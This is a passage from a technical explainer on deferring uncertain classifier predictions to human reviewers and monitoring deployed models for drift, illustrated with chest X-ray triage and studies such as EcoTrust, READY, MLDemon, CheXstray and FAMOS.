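The unusual X-ray ranks as clearly riskier than the ordinary one when w = 0.80, but as slightly safer when w = 0.95, even though its residual is more extreme than those of 99.9% of correctly classified images. A validation set of ordinary images contains few confident mistakes on unusual inputs, so it gives little reason to put more weight on the residual. A hospital worried about such mistakes could choose w using a validation set that includes some unusual images.

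Shin and Kim tested CANARY under 385 shift conditions, 77 for each of the five networks. For each network, 75 conditions used ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur, at five levels of severity. The other two used ImageNet-A, natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, renditions of ImageNet objects. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the lowest area possible at the same accuracy, so that a more accurate classifier gains no advantage. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

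The improvements were mostly small. AUROC here compares pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction.

| Network | w | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0146 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0280 |

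On ViT-B/16, the average gain of 0.0008 means CANARY ranks 8 more pairs in 10,000 correctly. It gives confidence a weight of 0.95, so it could hardly have done much better or worse, which partly explains why it almost never lost. For most networks, the gains were several times larger on natural changes, but these changes make up only 10 of the 385 conditions.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps most when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. The version with less informative confidence gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. A hospital could measure how well confidence ranks errors on its own validation X-rays before deciding whether CANARY is worth the extra work.

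SIRC performed similarly on average but was less dependable. With a residual as its familiarity score, it matched or beat confidence in 289 of the 385 conditions, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.039. On ResNet-50, the two methods were nearly tied.

All of these test images show kinds of object that the classifiers were trained to recognize, so the results do not indicate how well CANARY would perform on a disease absent from its training data. Shin and Kim also point out that CANARY cannot detect a mistake on an image that looks typical of the wrong class. If the new scanner shows healthy tissue in the same shade of grey as fluid on the old one, a healthy chest may have the residual of a typical pneumonia case, and CANARY would then give it a good score.

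## Review costs, limited reviewers and reviewer mistakes

The rules in the previous section assign the same penalty to every mistake on a familiar case and do not account for what happens after a deferral. In a hospital, a missed pneumonia usually does more harm than a false alarm, and the radiologist who reads a deferred X-ray has limited time and may also misread it.

### When a review is worth its cost

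Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set out the comparison for a classifier with two possible answers. Let r be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, p the probability of pneumonia and a the reviewer's accuracy. The expected costs of the two decisions are

accept: r × c_error

defer: c_review + (1 − a) × (p × c_miss + (1 − p) × c_false)

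If the classifier predicts "normal", a wrong answer is a miss, so c_error equals c_miss. If it predicts "pneumonia", a wrong answer is a false alarm, so c_error equals c_false. The second line adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes to the cost of the review. As before, the hospital should defer when accepting the prediction has the higher expected cost.

A perfect reviewer has an accuracy of 1, so the rule becomes to defer when r > c_review / c_error. Yu and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. The threshold is then 1/100 = 0.01 when the classifier predicts "normal" and 1/3 = 0.333 when it predicts "pneumonia". The table applies both thresholds to four invented X-rays.

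| X-ray | Classifier's answer | Chance it is wrong | Expected cost of accepting | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 0.5% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | Normal | 4% | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| C | Pneumonia | 45% | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| D | Pneumonia | 20% | 0.60 | −0.40 |

B and C go to a radiologist but D does not, even though the classifier is five times as likely to be wrong about D as about B.

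If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold for "normal" rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but reviewing a "pneumonia" answer is no longer worthwhile. Even if the classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong, accepting its "pneumonia" answer costs 1.5, while a review costs 1 + 0.05 × 51.5 = 3.6, because the reviewer may overrule a correct "pneumonia" and miss the disease. Under these costs, reviewing such an X-ray is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right more than 99% of the time.

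This calculation assumes that reviewers make both kinds of mistake equally often. A radiologist who knows how harmful a miss is will probably lean towards "pneumonia" in doubtful cases. A hospital that measures the two error rates separately can put both into the formula.

### Ranking cases when time is short

The last column of the table shows the saving from reviewing each X-ray, which is the cost of accepting minus the cost of deferring. If radiologists have time for at most k reviews, the total cost is lowest when they review the k X-rays with the largest savings, leaving out any with negative savings. If they have time for only one review, they should read B. A second review, of C, would save much less, and a third would increase the total cost. Unlike a limit, a quota makes radiologists read a fixed number of X-rays even if some of those reviews increase the total cost.

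A shortage of reviewers should also change the automatic answers. Suppose an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and no radiologist is free to review it. Missing pneumonia has a cost of 100, and a false alarm has a cost of 3. A classifier that gives the more probable answer outputs "normal", at an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The answer "pneumonia" has an expected cost of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. With these costs, "pneumonia" is the better automatic answer whenever its probability is above about 3%.

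Adjusting the automatic answers also changes the ranking. If the classifier still outputs "normal", reviewing this X-ray saves 9, three times as much as reviewing B. If the hospital adjusts the answers, reviewing this X-ray saves 1.7 and reviewing B saves 1.9, so B comes first.

### The Columbia River study

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on water temperatures in the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States. Water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. Their classifier, an ensemble of tree-based models, uses the weather at Portland airport and the flow and height of the river to predict whether the water is too warm on a given day. A miss is a day when the water is too warm but the classifier labels it safe. The costs of 100, 3 and 1 are illustrative, not measured.

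The data cover August to November from 1996 to 2024. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,086 days from before 2011, calibrated the review rule on 488 days from 2011 to 2014, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. They withheld the date from the classifier, which was right on 92.7% of the test days. A model given only the month was right on 94.1%, so the task is fairly easy.

Their system, EcoTrust, estimates the chance of an error from six groups of signals:

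- confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5
- the entropy of the prediction
- the spread of the ensemble's predictions
- whether two component predictions differ by more than a set amount
- two measures from conformal prediction, a method that returns every answer still plausible at a chosen level
- the Mahalanobis distance from the training data

It therefore combines familiarity with several kinds of uncertainty. A logistic regression estimates the probability of error from these signals. Because the calibration period contained few errors, Yu and colleagues added 707 predictions for earlier days, each made by models fitted only to data from before that day. This gave them 1,195 days, with about 98 errors.

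The table shows costs on the test days with a perfect reviewer. The cost for the classifier alone is calculated from the reported saving of 78.4%.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | 2.63 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |
| Classifier with its threshold adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| EcoTrust | 44% | 0.567 |
| Plain confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

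EcoTrust ranked errors better than plain confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost over a third more. It cost only slightly less than adjusting the classifier's threshold, which needs no reviewers. The order of the last two rows is not certain, because one missed day adds about 0.08 to the daily cost, and two more misses under plain confidence would have reversed them.

### Why the better ranking cost more

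The published figures imply that the classifier alone missed 30 warm days and raised 58 false alarms. EcoTrust sent 532 days to review, including all 30 misses and 7 of the false alarms. Its cost came from reviewing the other 495 days, which the classifier had classified correctly. Plain confidence needed about 375 reviews, and the difference in reviews accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15 gap in daily cost between the two methods.

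AUROC measures only the order of the scores, whereas the cost rule compares each score with a fixed threshold, so a score that ranks cases better can still lead to higher costs. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 X-rays normal and is wrong on 0.5% of the 700 easy ones and 5% of the 300 hard ones. One score separates the two groups perfectly, but its error probabilities are 2.4 times too high, at 1.2% and 12%. Both are above the 1% threshold, so radiologists read all 1,000 X-rays, at a cost of 1,000. A second score gives the correct probabilities for the two groups but places 30 easy X-rays in the hard group and 10 hard ones in the easy group. Radiologists read 320 X-rays, and misses among the other 680 cost about 385, for a total of about 705.

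EcoTrust had to be accurate near a probability of 1%, but 1,195 days with about 98 errors provide little evidence about so small a risk. AUROC also weights all errors equally, so a score can raise its AUROC by ranking false alarms better, even though each false alarm has a cost of only 3.

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, and EcoTrust had a lower cost than plain confidence on six. To test whether the extra signals were responsible, they also fitted a simpler model to the same labelled days, using only confidence and the predicted class. This recalibrated confidence also had a lower cost than plain confidence on six classifiers. EcoTrust had a lower cost than recalibrated confidence on seven of the 12, but its average cost was 0.008 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from just below zero to 0.017. The experiment therefore showed no reliable advantage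 from the extra signals.

Learning from past errors did help when confidence scores were badly wrong. On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident, the cost was 1.478 using confidence alone and 0.566 using EcoTrust. A team whose confidence scores are poorly calibrated has good reason to recalibrate them. Further signals are worth adding only if they lower the cost on the team's own later data.

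### A gate that flags every day

A learned error estimate can be too low on unfamiliar inputs, so EcoTrust includes a gate based on the Mahalanobis distance. If a day lies farther from the training data than 95% of the training days, the gate raises the estimated chance of error to at least one half. With the study's costs, accepting the answer has an expected cost of at least 50 if the classifier says "safe" and at least 1.5 if it says "warm". Both exceed the cost of a perfect review, so the day goes to a reviewer however confident the classifier is.

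Yu and colleagues applied the system, without retraining, to ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The gate flagged every day at every station for review. With a perfect reviewer, its cost was exactly 1 per day, the lowest of any policy at eight stations. The plain confidence policy sent 8% to 36% of days to review and never had the lowest cost.

Reviewing everything was a sensible response to such high error rates, but the gate did not identify the days that most needed attention. The reviewers did all the work, as they would have without a classifier. A less sensitive gate would not have helped, since the Mahalanobis gate still flagged every day when its threshold accepted 99% of the training days.

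The difference matters when reviewers cannot handle every case. Yu and colleagues also required each policy to review 10%, 30% or 50% of days at the new stations. When a reviewer who was right 95% of the time checked half of the days, the cost was 1.773 with EcoTrust, 1.778 with plain confidence and 1.865 with no review. Raising many estimates to one half gives no basis for choosing which of those days to review.

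The gate's guarantee also holds only if the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer were 95% accurate, the cost rule would accept every "warm" prediction on flagged days, for the same reason that it would accept every "pneumonia" prediction.

### How accurate reviewers must be

Deferral changes overall accuracy by

share of cases deferred × (reviewer's accuracy − classifier's accuracy on those cases)

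Review raises overall accuracy only when the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases. In the river study, the classifier was right on 495 of the 532 deferred days, or 93.05%. Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who made mistakes at random. Overall accuracy was 91.3% with a 90% accurate reviewer and 93.6% with a 95% accurate one, compared with 92.7% without review.

The break-even reviewer accuracy is very different if the aim is to reduce cost. EcoTrust's policy cost 0.567 per day with a perfect reviewer and 1.994 with a 70% accurate one, so each percentage point of accuracy lost added about 0.048. At that rate, the policy costs less than the classifier alone if reviewers are right more than about 57% of the time, but it costs less than the classifier with an adjusted threshold only if they are right more than 99% of the time. A hospital should therefore compare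 review with the best automatic policy available, not with an untuned classifier.

Including the reviewer's true accuracy in the rule reduces the damage. With the 70% accurate reviewer, it lowered the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563 and the share of days reviewed from 44% to 37%.

These simulated reviewers had the same accuracy every day. Real reviewers may find the deferred cases harder than average, as Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not*, a paper on review policies for AI agents. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

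In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, the classifier was right on 85% of the unfamiliar X-rays with low uncertainty and 60% of those with high uncertainty. Suppose radiologists are right on 95% of familiar X-rays but only 82% of unfamiliar ones. Reviewing the 300 unfamiliar X-rays with low uncertainty would replace 45 classifier errors with 54 radiologist errors. Reviewing the 200 with high uncertainty would still reduce errors from 80 to 36.

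A hospital should measure its radiologists' accuracy on deferred cases, for example by comparing a sample of their readings with later confirmed diagnoses. If it used their overall accuracy instead, it would expect both reviews to help.

### Uncertainty or a trained deferral rule

Learned deferral trains the classifier to decide when to defer to a human, by adding "defer" to its possible answers and penalizing its use. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such methods with five that defer when uncertainty is above a threshold. The comparison used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. For each share of images deferred, Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy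 on healthy eyes) on the remaining images.

On familiar images, both learned methods improved as they deferred more images, but got worse past about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Small changes in the cost setting greatly changed the number of deferrals, and each new setting required retraining. One method mostly deferred glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. A clinic that considers missed glaucoma far worse than extra reviews might accept this, but it lowers balanced accuracy on the remaining images.

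With softmax confidence, accuracy rose as intended when more uncertain images went to review. It also rose with SWAG, which samples ten versions of a network from a distribution fitted to its weights during training. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the remaining images fell as more images went to review.

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise. SWAG again gave the best results and dropout the worst among the uncertainty methods. Blur had little effect on most methods, but on noisy images only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still worked as intended. At some settings, one learned method deferred fewer images when the deferral cost was lowered, although it should have deferred more. The results favour uncertainty over learned deferral, but they cover only one data set and two learned methods.

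The researchers also tested the models on photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data. No model performed acceptably, with AUROCs ranging from 0.41 to 0.61. One ensemble correctly classified 97% of healthy eyes but only 4% of glaucoma cases. The researchers did not test deferral on these photographs because no choice of which cases to defer could have made such a classifier useful.

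### The same uncertainty with different deferral rules

Which cases people review depends on the deferral rule as well as the uncertainty estimate. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, kept the estimate fixed and changed the rule. The network classified each pixel in photographs of the retina as blood vessel or background, and could defer pixels individually.

Maganti tested three rules for choosing which pixels to defer. The first uses one uncertainty threshold for all images. The second defers the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image. The third multiplies uncertainty by 1 − c, where c runs from 0 for a vessel probability of 0.5 to 1 for a probability of 0 or 1. Among equally uncertain pixels, the third rule therefore defers those with a vessel probability near 0.5 first. For example, if two pixels have an uncertainty of 0.05, one with a vessel probability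 of 0.52 scores 0.048 and one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008.

The uncertainty came from either dropout or test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of an image and measures how much its predictions differ. The last column shows how much lower the error rate was among accepted pixels than among all pixels. Deferring pixels at random would give a reduction of about zero.

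| Source of uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout | Quarter of each image | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Borderline first | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | One threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | Quarter of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Augmentation | Borderline first | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With dropout, the borderline-first rule reduced errors almost twice as much as a single threshold, with a third of the review load. With augmentation, switching from a single threshold to the borderline-first rule cut the review load by only about one percentage point. Maganti concludes that the deferral rule matters more than the source of uncertainty. The table supports a weaker claim, because replacing dropout with augmentation raised the error reduction from 42.4% to 79.5% with the same rule and review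 load.

The borderline-first rule is also likely to miss confident mistakes on unfamiliar images. It ranks confidently labeled pixels even lower than uncertainty alone would, so a reviewer is unlikely to see a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background.

In a further test, deferring a fixed share of each image reduced errors by 45.6%, but by only 7.9% when the images had mild noise and blur. The main comparison used only 20 test images and no human reviewers, and no doctor would review scattered pixels one at a time, so the percentages cannot be converted directly into working hours.

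### Testing a policy on cases that did not shape it

A team that tries many thresholds on one set of cases will tend to choose one that was lucky on those cases. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, built their READY framework to guard against this. They tested it on 16 AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can use tools and carry out several steps on their own. The agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were. The procedure has four steps:

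1. Split the questions at random into two sets of 375.
2. On the first set, find the confidence threshold that needs the fewest reviews while keeping the estimated share of correct final answers above the target by a safety margin of five percentage points.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the second set.
4. Approve the policy only if a 95% lower confidence bound on that share reaches the target.

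Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with the margin passed, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. Lucky thresholds explain only part of this difference. The lower bound was typically about three points below the estimate, so a policy that barely met the target would usually fail even without a lucky threshold.

The policy for the agent GLM-5.2 failed only on the second set. With a target of 76%, it had to reach at least 81% on the first set. On the second, its estimate was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. Another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every answer to human review, as with the river gate.

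Two models with nearly the same accuracy had different review loads. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first set and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but their approved policies sent 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers to review and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

No clinician reviewed any of these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of deferred cases correctly, and they calculated the lowest success rate at which each policy would still pass. That rate was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so the GPT-5.6-Luna policy would have failed if reviewers had done only slightly worse than assumed.

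A random split also tests a policy only on more cases of the same kind. The river study's split by date was a harder test, and Doku shows why that can matter in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if and only if cases just below any threshold are, on average, no more accurate than those above it. A team can check this condition by sorting labelled cases into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

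Doku then predicted film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings for the user and the film as the measure of confidence. On later ratings, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, slightly worse than dropping predictions at random. Users with many old ratings counted towards high confidence, even though their tastes could have changed. Using disagreement among five models worked better and lowered the typical error from 1.024 to 1.001. A hospital that expects its patients or equipment to change should therefore keep its most recent labelled X-rays for the final test, rather than a random sample from all years.

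## Deciding when to check the whole model

Checking the whole model takes a labelled sample and staff time, so the hospital needs a rule for when to do it. Each week it can look for three alerts: a shift in the inputs, a rise in average predictive uncertainty and a rise in the recent error rate.

### Combining three alerts

Suppose each of the three alerts sounds in 5% of weeks when nothing is wrong and detects 60% of real failures. If the alerts are independent, checking the whole model whenever any of them sounds would cause a false alarm in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of weeks when nothing is wrong and detect 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of real failures. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

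| Alerts required | False alarms, independent signals | Failures detected, independent signals | False alarms, partly shared cause | Concept drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 14.3% | 93.6% | 8.9% | 63.9% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| All | 0.01% | 21.6% | 3.0% | 0.15% |

Real signals are seldom independent. Average uncertainty and the most successful input-shift test in Rabanser and colleagues' work both use the classifier's softmax outputs, so one odd batch can trigger both alerts. The fourth column shows what happens if, in 3% of weeks, a single harmless event, such as a holiday with an unusual mix of patients, triggers all three signals. Each signal still gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, but "two of three" gives more than four times as many false alarms as it would with independent signals. Signals can also miss the same failures, which lowers the 93.6%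 detection rate. Three identical signals would give 5% false alarms and 60% detection under every rule.

The last column shows concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The error-rate alert still detects 60% of these failures, but the other two alerts go off only by chance, each in 5% of weeks. Requiring all three alerts would miss almost every such failure, and requiring two would miss 94%.

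The input and uncertainty signals should therefore never be able to block an alert based on the error rate. Alerting on any one signal avoids this but gives about seven false alarms a year. That is acceptable if an alert only leads radiologists to label more X-rays, but not if it takes the classifier out of use.

### MLDemon

Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, describe an early policy of this kind. Input signals affect only how often people label cases, and the accuracy estimate comes from the labels:

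1. Calculate an anomaly signal for the latest input. In most of the experiments, this came from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compared the model's confidence on the latest 75 inputs with its confidence on the 75 before them.
2. Find the signal's percentile among all earlier values.
3. Convert the percentile into a gap between labels, with a shorter gap for a more unusual signal.
4. Keep the gap within two limits. The labelling budget sets the shortest gap, and the tolerated error in the accuracy estimate sets the longest.
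5. Request a label once the gap has passed, and estimate accuracy from the latest n labels.

Suppose the gap between checks can range from 2 to 12 inputs. On a linear scale, a signal higher than 90% of earlier ones gives a gap of 3 inputs. Percentiles save the team from choosing an alert threshold, but they only show how a signal compares with earlier ones. Even in a quiet year, about a tenth of signals fall in the top tenth, and after a long disturbance, high values start to look normal.

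The longest gap is

k_max = (ℓ − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (½nΔ)

ε is the tolerated error, and Δ is the drift bound, the most that accuracy can change from one input to the next. If the team wants to estimate accuracy itself, ℓ equals ε. If it only needs to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, ℓ is the larger of ε and the distance between the estimate and the threshold.

The formula divides the tolerated error between two causes. The square root term allows for chance variation among the n labels, and the rest allows for the labels' age. If labels are k inputs apart, they are about ½nk inputs old on average, so accuracy may have changed by ½nkΔ.

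With n = 200, ε = 0.15 and Δ = 0.0001, chance variation accounts for 0.080 of the tolerance. Dividing the remaining 0.070 by 0.01 gives a gap of about 7 inputs. If estimated accuracy is 0.20 from the threshold, the gap grows to about 12, because a larger error would still leave the estimate on the correct side. If accuracy could change only a tenth as fast, the 7-input gap would be about 70.

A hospital doesn't know its drift bound, and a software update can change accuracy overnight. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the labelling rate depends on each assumption than for choosing an exact rate.

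### Comparison with two simpler policies

Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with two other policies. Under periodic labelling, people label a batch of inputs on a fixed schedule. With a batch of 200 and a budget of 10%, they label 200 inputs in a row and skip the next 1,800. Under alert-only labelling, people label a batch when the anomaly signal passes a threshold, and otherwise the old accuracy estimate stays in use. The alert-only policy in the comparison was Request-and-Reverify, which Shujian Yu, Wang and Príncipe introduced in 2018.

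The table gives each policy a score for how far its accuracy estimates were from the true accuracy over a range of labelling budgets, where lower is better.

| Stream | Inputs | What changes | MLDemon | Alert-only | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 7,400 | One inbox over time | 0.261 | 0.441 | 0.598 |
| Keystrokes | 1,500 | How four people type | 0.213 | 0.350 | 0.416 |
| Australian rain | 7,000 | Weather over years and places | 0.226 | 0.362 | 0.542 |
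| Facial emotion | 1,000 | Share of elderly Black people | 0.280 | 0.345 | 0.685 |
| Face recognition | 1,000 | Share of people in masks | 0.226 | 0.209 | 0.295 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Share of newer photographs | 0.156 | 0.190 | 0.688 |
| Five clusters | 6,000 | Artificial clusters move | 0.198 | 0.396 | 0.296 |
| Four clusters | 20,000 | Artificial clusters rotate | 0.331 | 0.440 | 0.308 |

MLDemon was best on six of the eight streams. Ginart and colleagues also used two measures of whether a policy put accuracy on the correct side of a threshold. Across all three measures, MLDemon was best in 19 of 24 comparisons and at most 22% worse than the best policy in the others. Alert-only labelling beat periodic labelling on six streams, so the input signals were often informative. When they were not, as with the moving clusters, alert-only labelling did much worse.

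The experiments used only 15 labels for each estimate. With so few, chance variation alone accounts for the whole tolerance in the formula unless the tolerance is above about 26 percentage points. So the results support the policy in practice but do not test its guarantee at a useful precision. Ginart and colleagues also assumed that correct labels arrive almost immediately, which is rarely true in a hospital.

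### Why a minimum audit rate matters

Under alert-only labelling, nobody labels any data during concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% this way, the accuracy estimate would stay at 95%, no matter how slowly accuracy fell.

Ginart and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a policy's loss as the cost of its labels plus the average error of its accuracy estimates. With MLDemon or periodic labelling, the worst-case loss shrinks as drift slows, roughly in proportion to Δ^(1/4), and no policy can achieve a better rate. With alert-only labelling, the worst-case loss doesn't shrink, whichever detector the team uses.

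This guarantee comes from MLDemon's minimum labelling rate. In the worst case, the anomaly signal does not improve that rate compared with periodic labelling, but it is useful because most cases are less difficult.

A hospital can work out its own minimum from the delay it will accept. In the earlier example, a window of 200 needed 185 labelled cases to detect a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%. To detect this change within two weeks, radiologists would have to label about 14 random X-rays a day. Any delay before the labels arrive would add to the two weeks.

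### Work since MLDemon

In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a model to predict income using Californian data from a US census survey, then applied it to other places. The inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the error rate, 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Because similar shifts can accompany fewer or more errors, an input shift in Cao's system can trigger labelling but never an alarm.

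Cao proves that any policy that ignores the inputs when requesting labels cannot avoid a delay. If it labels one input in 100 and a change comes just after a label, the change goes unobserved for the next 99 inputs. An input alert can start labelling sooner. The table shows the average number of inputs before an alarm on the income data, with a normal labelling budget of 1%. Each run stopped after 200,000 inputs.

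| What triggers extra labelling | Inputs shift and errors rise | Only the correct answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Input alerts | 1,063 to 2,030 | 136,060, with no alarm in 153 of 500 runs |
| Earlier labels | About 3.5 times as many | 4,906 |
| Both, sharing the budget | About the same as input alerts | 9,614 |

Using both methods was almost as fast as using the better one when the inputs shifted. It was about half as fast when they didn't, because each method had half the budget. The main drawback was that input alerts in DC led to requests for more than 99% of all labels, even though the model had improved there. This happened because the 1% budget applied only while the data resembled California's. A hospital needs a maximum labelling rate as well as a minimum, and MLDemon's shortest gap sets a maximum.

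Input signals seem more useful for deciding when to label than for deciding which cases to label. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies classifiers that recognise internet-connected devices from their network traffic. Retraining on randomly chosen traffic kept the classifier more accurate than retraining on cases that a drift detector selected. The paper recommends labelling more when behaviour changes more, within a fixed budget.

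Other methods collect some labels where errors are likely. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) divides each batch of labels between regions with large recent errors and regions that nobody has checked lately. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) samples likely errors more heavily within groups and corrects for this with weights, as in the audit example. Marsigli finds that this gives more precise error estimates from the same number of labels, though a very poor guess about where the errors are can reduce the gain.

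### CheXstray

Hospitals often have to monitor a classifier before they have any labels. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combine many comparisons of chest X-rays into one score:

1. Collect the X-rays from the last 30 days, and repeat this each day.
2. Compare them with a reference set in three ways: by metadata, such as the patient's age and the view, by image features from a separate network, and by the classifier's output probabilities.
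3. Subtract each comparison's usual value and divide by its usual variation, so that all are on the same scale.
4. Weight each one by how closely it followed the classifier's AUROC on validation data, then add them up.

A lower score means recent X-rays are less like the reference set. Soin and colleagues tested the score on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using a classifier trained only on frontal views. When they added side views, the AUROC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4. With side views alone, the AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. When they added three children's X-rays for every ordinary one, the score fell much more than the AUROC. They consider that alert appropriate because such classifiers are usually not approved for use on children.

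The score also followed performance closely when the researchers replaced ordinary X-rays with ones that were difficult for the classifier. However, they had set the weights using difficult X-rays selected in a similar way, which made a close match more likely.

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a later version on a real change, using all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. In this version, a higher score means a larger difference. They set an alert level of 10 in advance. The score passed it in March 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, and stayed high.

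Performance changed in both directions. The table shows how often the AUROC for four findings stayed within its normal range, defined as within three standard deviations of the reference average.

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

Detection of enlarged hearts got much worse, but detection of lung opacity improved. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. The evidence for sensitivity is limited because the study covers one hospital and essentially one event, and the daily windows overlap almost completely.

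The metadata also suggested a cause. The share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%, and hearts look larger in this view. Knowing this, a hospital could audit or defer those X-rays and keep using the classifier for other patients.

### The FAMOS study

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested whether one platform could monitor products from different companies. They ran two commercial chest X-ray classifiers on stored images at two hospital groups in the UK's National Health Service, 898 at the first and 564 at the second. Each site processed its own images and shared only summary results, which reached a dashboard after an average of 20 seconds. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

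FAMOS monitored three things. For inputs, it measured each image's Mahalanobis distance from the average image and flagged 78 of the 898 at the first site. The researchers had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so just under 10% would be flagged whatever their quality. They report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, mostly poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78. They did not measure whether the classifiers made more mistakes on these images.

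For outputs, FAMOS tracked how often each classifier reported each finding, adjusting for the patients' age and sex. It added up evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Four findings triggered an alert, three for one product and one for the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some of these alerts may be false.

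The third measure was how often human readers agreed with the classifiers. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. Agreement was stable at the first site. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 71% to 83%, although no individual reader crossed the limit for an alert. Luis and colleagues note that they could not tell justified trust from over-reliance without confirmed diagnoses.

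If a hospital uses radiologists' reports as labels, and the radiologists increasingly accept the classifier's answer, the measured error rate falls even when the classifier hasn't improved. At least some audit readers should therefore not see the classifier's answer.

The platform deleted the second site's input and output data after 30 days. Diagnoses can take six weeks, so a hospital needs to keep monitoring data for longer than that. The study showed that this kind of monitoring is technically possible, but it did not test what staff should do after an alert.

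### Advice from radiology societies

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that hospitals re-evaluate classifiers they cannot monitor in real time at least once a year, using recent local cases. Its summary contains a weaker recommendation, that hospitals reconsider each year whether they need to assess performance.

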